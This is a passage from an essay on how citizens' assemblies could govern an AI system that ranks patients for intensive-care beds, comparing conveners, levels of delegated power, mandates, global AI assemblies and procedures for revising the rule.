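Most people would still feel that something was missing, which suggests that a panel's authority does not come only from its accuracy. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her. If she is unconscious, doctors may act on the best evidence of what she would have wanted. The same reasoning might justify consulting simulated citizens about an emergency that a panel had not foreseen, when there is no way to ask real ones. It is a poor reason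 to skip the panel, because a government can ask people about ventilators years before a pandemic.

Unlike a forecast of their votes, real members can also reject the question, as several of the triage panels tried to do, and explain themselves to Ruth's family afterwards. A member who votes for a rule knows that she or her mother may one day be the patient who loses under it, a risk that an agent does not face. Zhang argued along related lines in the Schmidt Sciences interview, saying that people with conflicting views have to talk to one another to find solutions they can accept, and that assemblies can build trust in government. Her point about trust is weaker for the vast majority of people, who do not take part in an assembly.

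A defender of simulation could reply that a panel can't impose a rule, so if a legislature adopts it, it may not matter whether citizens, civil servants or software wrote the first draft. But lawmakers who adopted a simulated panel's draft could not tell Ruth's family that ordinary people had heard the arguments on both sides and accepted the rule for themselves, only that a simulation had predicted they would. The agents would be more useful before a real panel meets. They could work through hundreds of versions of a ventilator rule and find the tradeoffs most likely to divide people, so the members could spend their few days together on those.

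## Who would convene the body, and how binding would its rule be?

Suppose a network of 12 hospitals wants an AI system to rank patients for intensive care when beds run out. The system would use each patient's file to estimate her chance of recovery, a doctor would confirm the estimate, and a formula would turn the estimates into a ranking. The directors have announced that a citizens' assembly of 60 local people will decide what goes into the formula.

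The announcement doesn't settle how much power the assembly will have. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI depends on who takes part at which stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. The directors could run the assembly well and still keep all the control by asking it only how staff should break the news to families.

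### Choosing a convener

The developer could act fastest, because it can change the system for every customer at once. But it earns money from each sale, so it has little reason to ask citizens whether hospitals should use such a system at all. It also can't make a hospital follow the ranking.

The network controls its own wards and holds the patient records an assembly would need for simulations, but it has a conflict of interest over money and blame. A rule that favours short stays frees beds sooner and costs less, and directors who fear a lawsuit will like whichever rule is easiest to defend. Directors may also prefer to discuss who gets the last bed rather than why they closed 20 beds last year. Other hospitals could ignore the network's rule, whereas the Canadian triage panels wanted one protocol for all hospitals.

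A health regulator could impose the same rule on every hospital, and it neither sells software nor pays for beds, but that doesn't guarantee its independence. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several AI companies and then joined a government task force that manages relations with them. It also criticises a safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. The body is modelled on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but a federal agency supervises the brokers, and nobody would supervise the AI companies' version. An assembly that answered only to the hospital network would have the same weakness.

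A legislature has the most power, since it can write the rule into law and fund more beds. But its members want to be re-elected and may use an assembly to avoid blame for a decision they should defend themselves. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would stop the US government from dictating many of the values in the documents that developers write to shape their models. Lawmakers could still regulate conduct, refuse to buy unsuitable models and require companies to publish these documents. A law on how hospitals allocate beds would therefore be easier to defend in court than one on what a developer's model should value.

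Governments can also use their buying power. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council that would write constitutions for AI models. Companies would have to train their models on these constitutions to qualify for certain federal contracts. A state with public hospitals could similarly buy only ranking systems that follow the assembly's formula.

A government can convene a large mini-public on AI, as Taiwan's did in 2024. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about scam advertisements made with AI. According to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, the organisers then chose 447 people to match the population and seated them in groups of ten. An idea went forward only if its author convinced the other nine people in the group.

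Dividing the convener's job would probably work best for the 12 hospitals. The legislature or health department would authorise the assembly and pay for it, and an independent organisation would draft the question and choose the witnesses. The network and the developer would give evidence. If lawmakers refused to act, the network could convene the assembly itself, provided it gave up control of the question. Members should be free to reject the system, so the question should not be "How should the system rank patients?", which presupposes one.

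### When AI companies do the consulting

Critics of AI companies' consultations say the companies keep this control. In DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz calls the experiments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta important building blocks but finds three faults. The companies set the agenda, so key questions are often excluded. They treat the public's answers as advice. They also use methods that fall short of established standards, such as meeting people only online or filtering out those who know little about AI. She asks whether a process can ever provide real oversight of the organisation that commissioned it.

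Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, makes a related complaint about the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. He praises the company for explaining its reasoning, but argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. People in dozens of countries use Claude, but a team in San Francisco chose its values. Abiri is most frustrated that the constitution never mentions Anthropic's own 2023 experiment with principles drawn from the public. Anthropic did use one principle from that experiment in an earlier Claude model, but nothing obliged the company to go further.

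Companies also tend to consult their customers. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. But the people a system affects may never use it. In Ruth's case, the user of the ranking system would be the hospital.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI explains why it kept the final decision. Its staff reviewed the public's preferences alongside its safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants could not see. Someone judging one answer at a time, for instance, may not notice that a permissive rule would help someone else manipulate millions of people. OpenAI set some proposals aside "based on principle or feasibility". It also acknowledged that it had selected the examples participants judged, that participants had not weighed principles against one another, and that it had not checked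 its final proposals with them.

Some review of this kind is necessary, because the hospital network might discover that its laboratories are too slow to deliver a result the formula needs. That would be a reason for the directors to send the formula back to the assembly with an explanation rather than rewrite it themselves.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a better defence of company-run processes. Developers know their systems, can act sooner than regulators and work across borders, and some governments are less democratic than a well-run corporate panel would be. This argument is fair for rules about chatbots, which change every few months. It is weaker for intensive care, because hospitals already operate under national law and officials can write a triage protocol years before they need it.

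### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and his co-authors also propose a scale for how much power an authority has handed over. They borrowed the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control moves in stages from the driver to the machine.

| Level | How the decision is made | In the hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority decides alone | The directors write the formula |
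| 1 | A democratic process informs the authority | The assembly makes recommendations, and the directors interpret them |
| 2 | The process produces a finished rule, which applies unless the authority amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand | The assembly's formula goes into use unless the directors have one of the listed grounds for stopping it |
| 3 | The result is binding if it is lawful and feasible | The directors must use the formula |
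| 4 | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition occurs | A new assembly meets whenever the developer replaces the survival model |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes | A standing citizens' body decides when to call assemblies and what they may settle |

On this scale, Meta's community forums are at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 experiment as arguably a move from level 0 to level 1. It would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles.

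A high level shows only that a body has received power, and that body may be a bad one. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, is at level 4 for those rulings, although nobody designed it to represent the public. The Seattle dialysis committee also had the final say over its patients. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge quality separately. They ask whether the process is representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public trusts the arrangement. If the arrangement does poorly on these questions, moving up a level may only make a bad decision harder to reverse.

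They see a stronger moral case for giving up power when a decision affects third parties who cannot easily opt out and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Ranking patients for intensive care meets these conditions, so the network should aim higher than level 1.

The network can reach level 2 only if the assembly delivers a rule that the hospitals can use as it stands. If members voted only to "balance efficiency with fairness", the directors would have to write the formula, and the network would be back at level 1, whatever it had promised.

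### Four possible mandates

The simplest way to compare mandates is to ask what happens if the directors do nothing.

| Mandate | If the directors disagree | If they do nothing | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | They can ignore it | Nothing changes | 1 |
| Advice that they must answer in public | They publish their reasons for rejecting it | Nothing changes, but they have visibly missed a deadline | 1 |
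| A default | They can override it on listed grounds, with reasons | The assembly's rule takes effect | 2 |
| A binding decision | They must comply, or ask a court or the legislature to intervene | The assembly's rule takes effect | 3 |

Snohomish County's assembly gave plain advice, which the council has shown no sign of adopting. If the council had been required to answer the recommendations, residents would at least have had a list of refusals to dispute. England's NICE gave a good answer of this kind when it rejected its Citizens Council's view on rescuing identifiable patients. But an organisation could meet such a requirement by replying to every recommendation without adopting any.

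A default changes who has to make the effort. The directors would have to act, in public, to stop the assembly's rule. How much this protects the rule depends on the grounds for an override, because if "operational reasons" were enough, the default would soon turn into advice. The network could limit the grounds to three:

- The rule is unlawful.
- Staff cannot get the necessary data in time.
- New evidence shows a serious effect that the assembly did not consider.

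The directors would publish their reasons before an override took effect, unlike the board that changed the weights used to allocate donor lungs in the United States before asking for comment. The override would lapse after 90 days unless a group of members was called back and agreed to it.

A binding decision protects the rule better against directors who want to weaken it. But if the assembly made mistakes, patients would suffer from them while lawyers argued over whether anyone could correct them. Lafont's objection about blind deference also applies most strongly to a binding decision. A default seems better for this network. Someone who deeply distrusted the directors could reasonably disagree, and might prefer a decision that was binding for a short time, such as the two years Ovadya and his co-authors give as an example.

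Under any of these mandates, a promise by the current directors may not bind the next ones. The network would need to write the assembly's authority into its licence or founding rules, or persuade the legislature to do so.

### Values before, review after

An assembly that meets for a few weekends cannot continuously supervise an AI system. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes that assemblies set values and acceptable risks in advance, and afterwards judge whether institutions acted properly. Experts would diagnose technical failures, which takes speed and specialised knowledge. Officials would handle emergencies within limits the assembly had already set.

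Suppose the system starts ranking patients from one of the 12 hospitals too low during a bad flu winter. Engineers find that the hospital's laboratory reports a blood test in different units, a mismatch that 60 citizens would have been unlikely to discover. Officials use a fallback that the assembly approved beforehand, such as ranking patients by two doctors' estimates, until the engineers fix the error. The following spring, a panel examines whether the officials switched quickly enough and whether they told the families of patients who lost a bed.

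The division is sensible, but the boundary between diagnosis and values is less clear than the post suggests. Suppose the engineers also find that the system underestimates survival by five percentage points for people with a rare muscle disease. Experts can measure the error, but whether to switch off the system because of it is partly a moral question, since the fallback might be fairer to those patients but lead to more deaths overall. The assembly could set in advance the largest error it would tolerate for any group, but it would not foresee every case.

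The network would also have to choose the reviewers. The original members know what they meant by their rule, but they would be judging their own work. New members would be more detached but might misread the rule. A mixed panel would probably work best.

### Whose public?

For a single hospital network, the assembly's members should come from the whole area it serves, because anyone there could need a bed. Choosing members is harder if the developer sells the same system in Canada, Germany and Japan. A formula that counted long-term survival would probably be unlawful in Germany, and the Moral Machine experiment showed that attitudes to age differ between countries.

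A single world panel would give most countries almost no voice. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's people, so it would average half a seat on a panel of 100 drawn in proportion to population. A compromise between countries might also satisfy none of them.

The alternative is to share the parts of the system that concern facts and let each country set the priorities. The developer could supply the same method of predicting survival everywhere, after testing it on local patients, and a panel in each country would write the formula that uses the prediction. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a similar model for public dialogue on AI, in which local partners follow a common framework and a global report combines their findings. Chwalisz also favours local governance and reports more than 150 examples of local AI policies. However, a local majority can be as unfair to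 a minority as a distant company can, so the legal and moral exclusions would have to apply to every panel.

### Plans for a global assembly

The largest recent proposals concern AI as a whole. In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed a three-stage process. AI models would first consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a statement of what the technology should and should not do, keeping regional differences visible. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, national assemblies would feed into a global one, and she considers the United Nations the natural body to convene it. The result would have roughly the force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

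A month later, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) called for a global citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems. The assembly would be independent of the companies and of national governments. The argument relies on the stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and be sure of a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare.

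Some invented numbers show why doubt matters so much. Suppose slowing down together is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. If a company thinks that each of its n − 1 rivals will hold back with probability q, independently of the others, it should slow down only if

4qⁿ⁻¹ > 2.

With two companies, q must be above 50%. With five, it must be above 84%.

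Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. Outside evaluators can check what a company is doing, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom that company brought in and who apply its own risk thresholds. The assembly would be a witness that all sides could believe. The argument works only if every company and government prefers a shared slowdown to a lead. One that would rather have the lead does not need reassurance, and a credible assembly could not change its mind.

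Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Connected by Data runs it for now. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

Neither Landemore and Tang's assembly nor the Citizens' Track concerns rules for who should bear a harm. Even a fully successful assembly on the pace of AI could leave Ruth's hospital without a triage protocol. The network can still learn from the proposals about independence, because a family that has lost a bed will distrust witnesses chosen by the hospital at least as much as one AI company distrusts witnesses chosen by another.

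### Changing the rule

The network's rule should be replaced after a fixed term, perhaps three years, because medicine changes and so do the people who live under the rule. The old rule should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Otherwise, directors who disliked it could get rid of it by failing to call a new assembly. An outside body should have the power to convene the assembly if the directors are late.

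Members should meet again sooner if there is a new survival model, a change in the law or a large gap between predicted and actual results. To reveal such a gap, the network would have to publish who received beds, who was refused and who survived, broken down by age, sex, race, income and disability, without identifying anyone.

Recalling the assembly would also require enough cases to tell whether a gap between the simulated and actual results is more than chance. Suppose the assembly approved its formula after a simulation in which patients over 65 got 30% of the beds, and in practice they get 24%. After 50 decisions the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the six-point gap could easily be chance. After 400 it is about 4.5 points, so the gap is probably real. But the actual patients may have differed from those in the simulation, so analysts should rerun the formula on the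 actual patients before anyone recalls the assembly.

Patients will notice some problems that statistics don't show. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends on people having a say in a system's design and being able to object to it, and even withdraw their consent, once it is in use. It recommends collecting individual reports to reveal patterns. One family cannot know whether the system misread a relative's speech impairment only once or does so regularly, but 15 similar reports would justify an investigation.

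An individual appeal has to be much faster. Ruth will die within hours without a ventilator, so she can't wait for a committee that meets weekly. A doctor who has treated neither patient could recheck the facts within an hour, and Owen, who can survive for a day or two, could safely wait that long. The doctor could correct Ruth's 50% estimate if it came from an outdated scan. She could not put Ruth first just because she disagreed with the rule, since the outcome would then depend on which doctor was on duty. Objections to the rule itself would go to the regulator and to the next assembly.

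Finally, the network should keep a public record of every change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rules as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts. A hospital's process would need to distinguish repairs from changes in priority. One entry might record that an engineer corrected the units of a blood test on 3 March, that a safety officer approved the correction, and that the ranking stayed the same in all of the assembly's test cases. If a new survival model then reversed the ranking in four of those cases, the next entry would also have to include who accepted the change and why.
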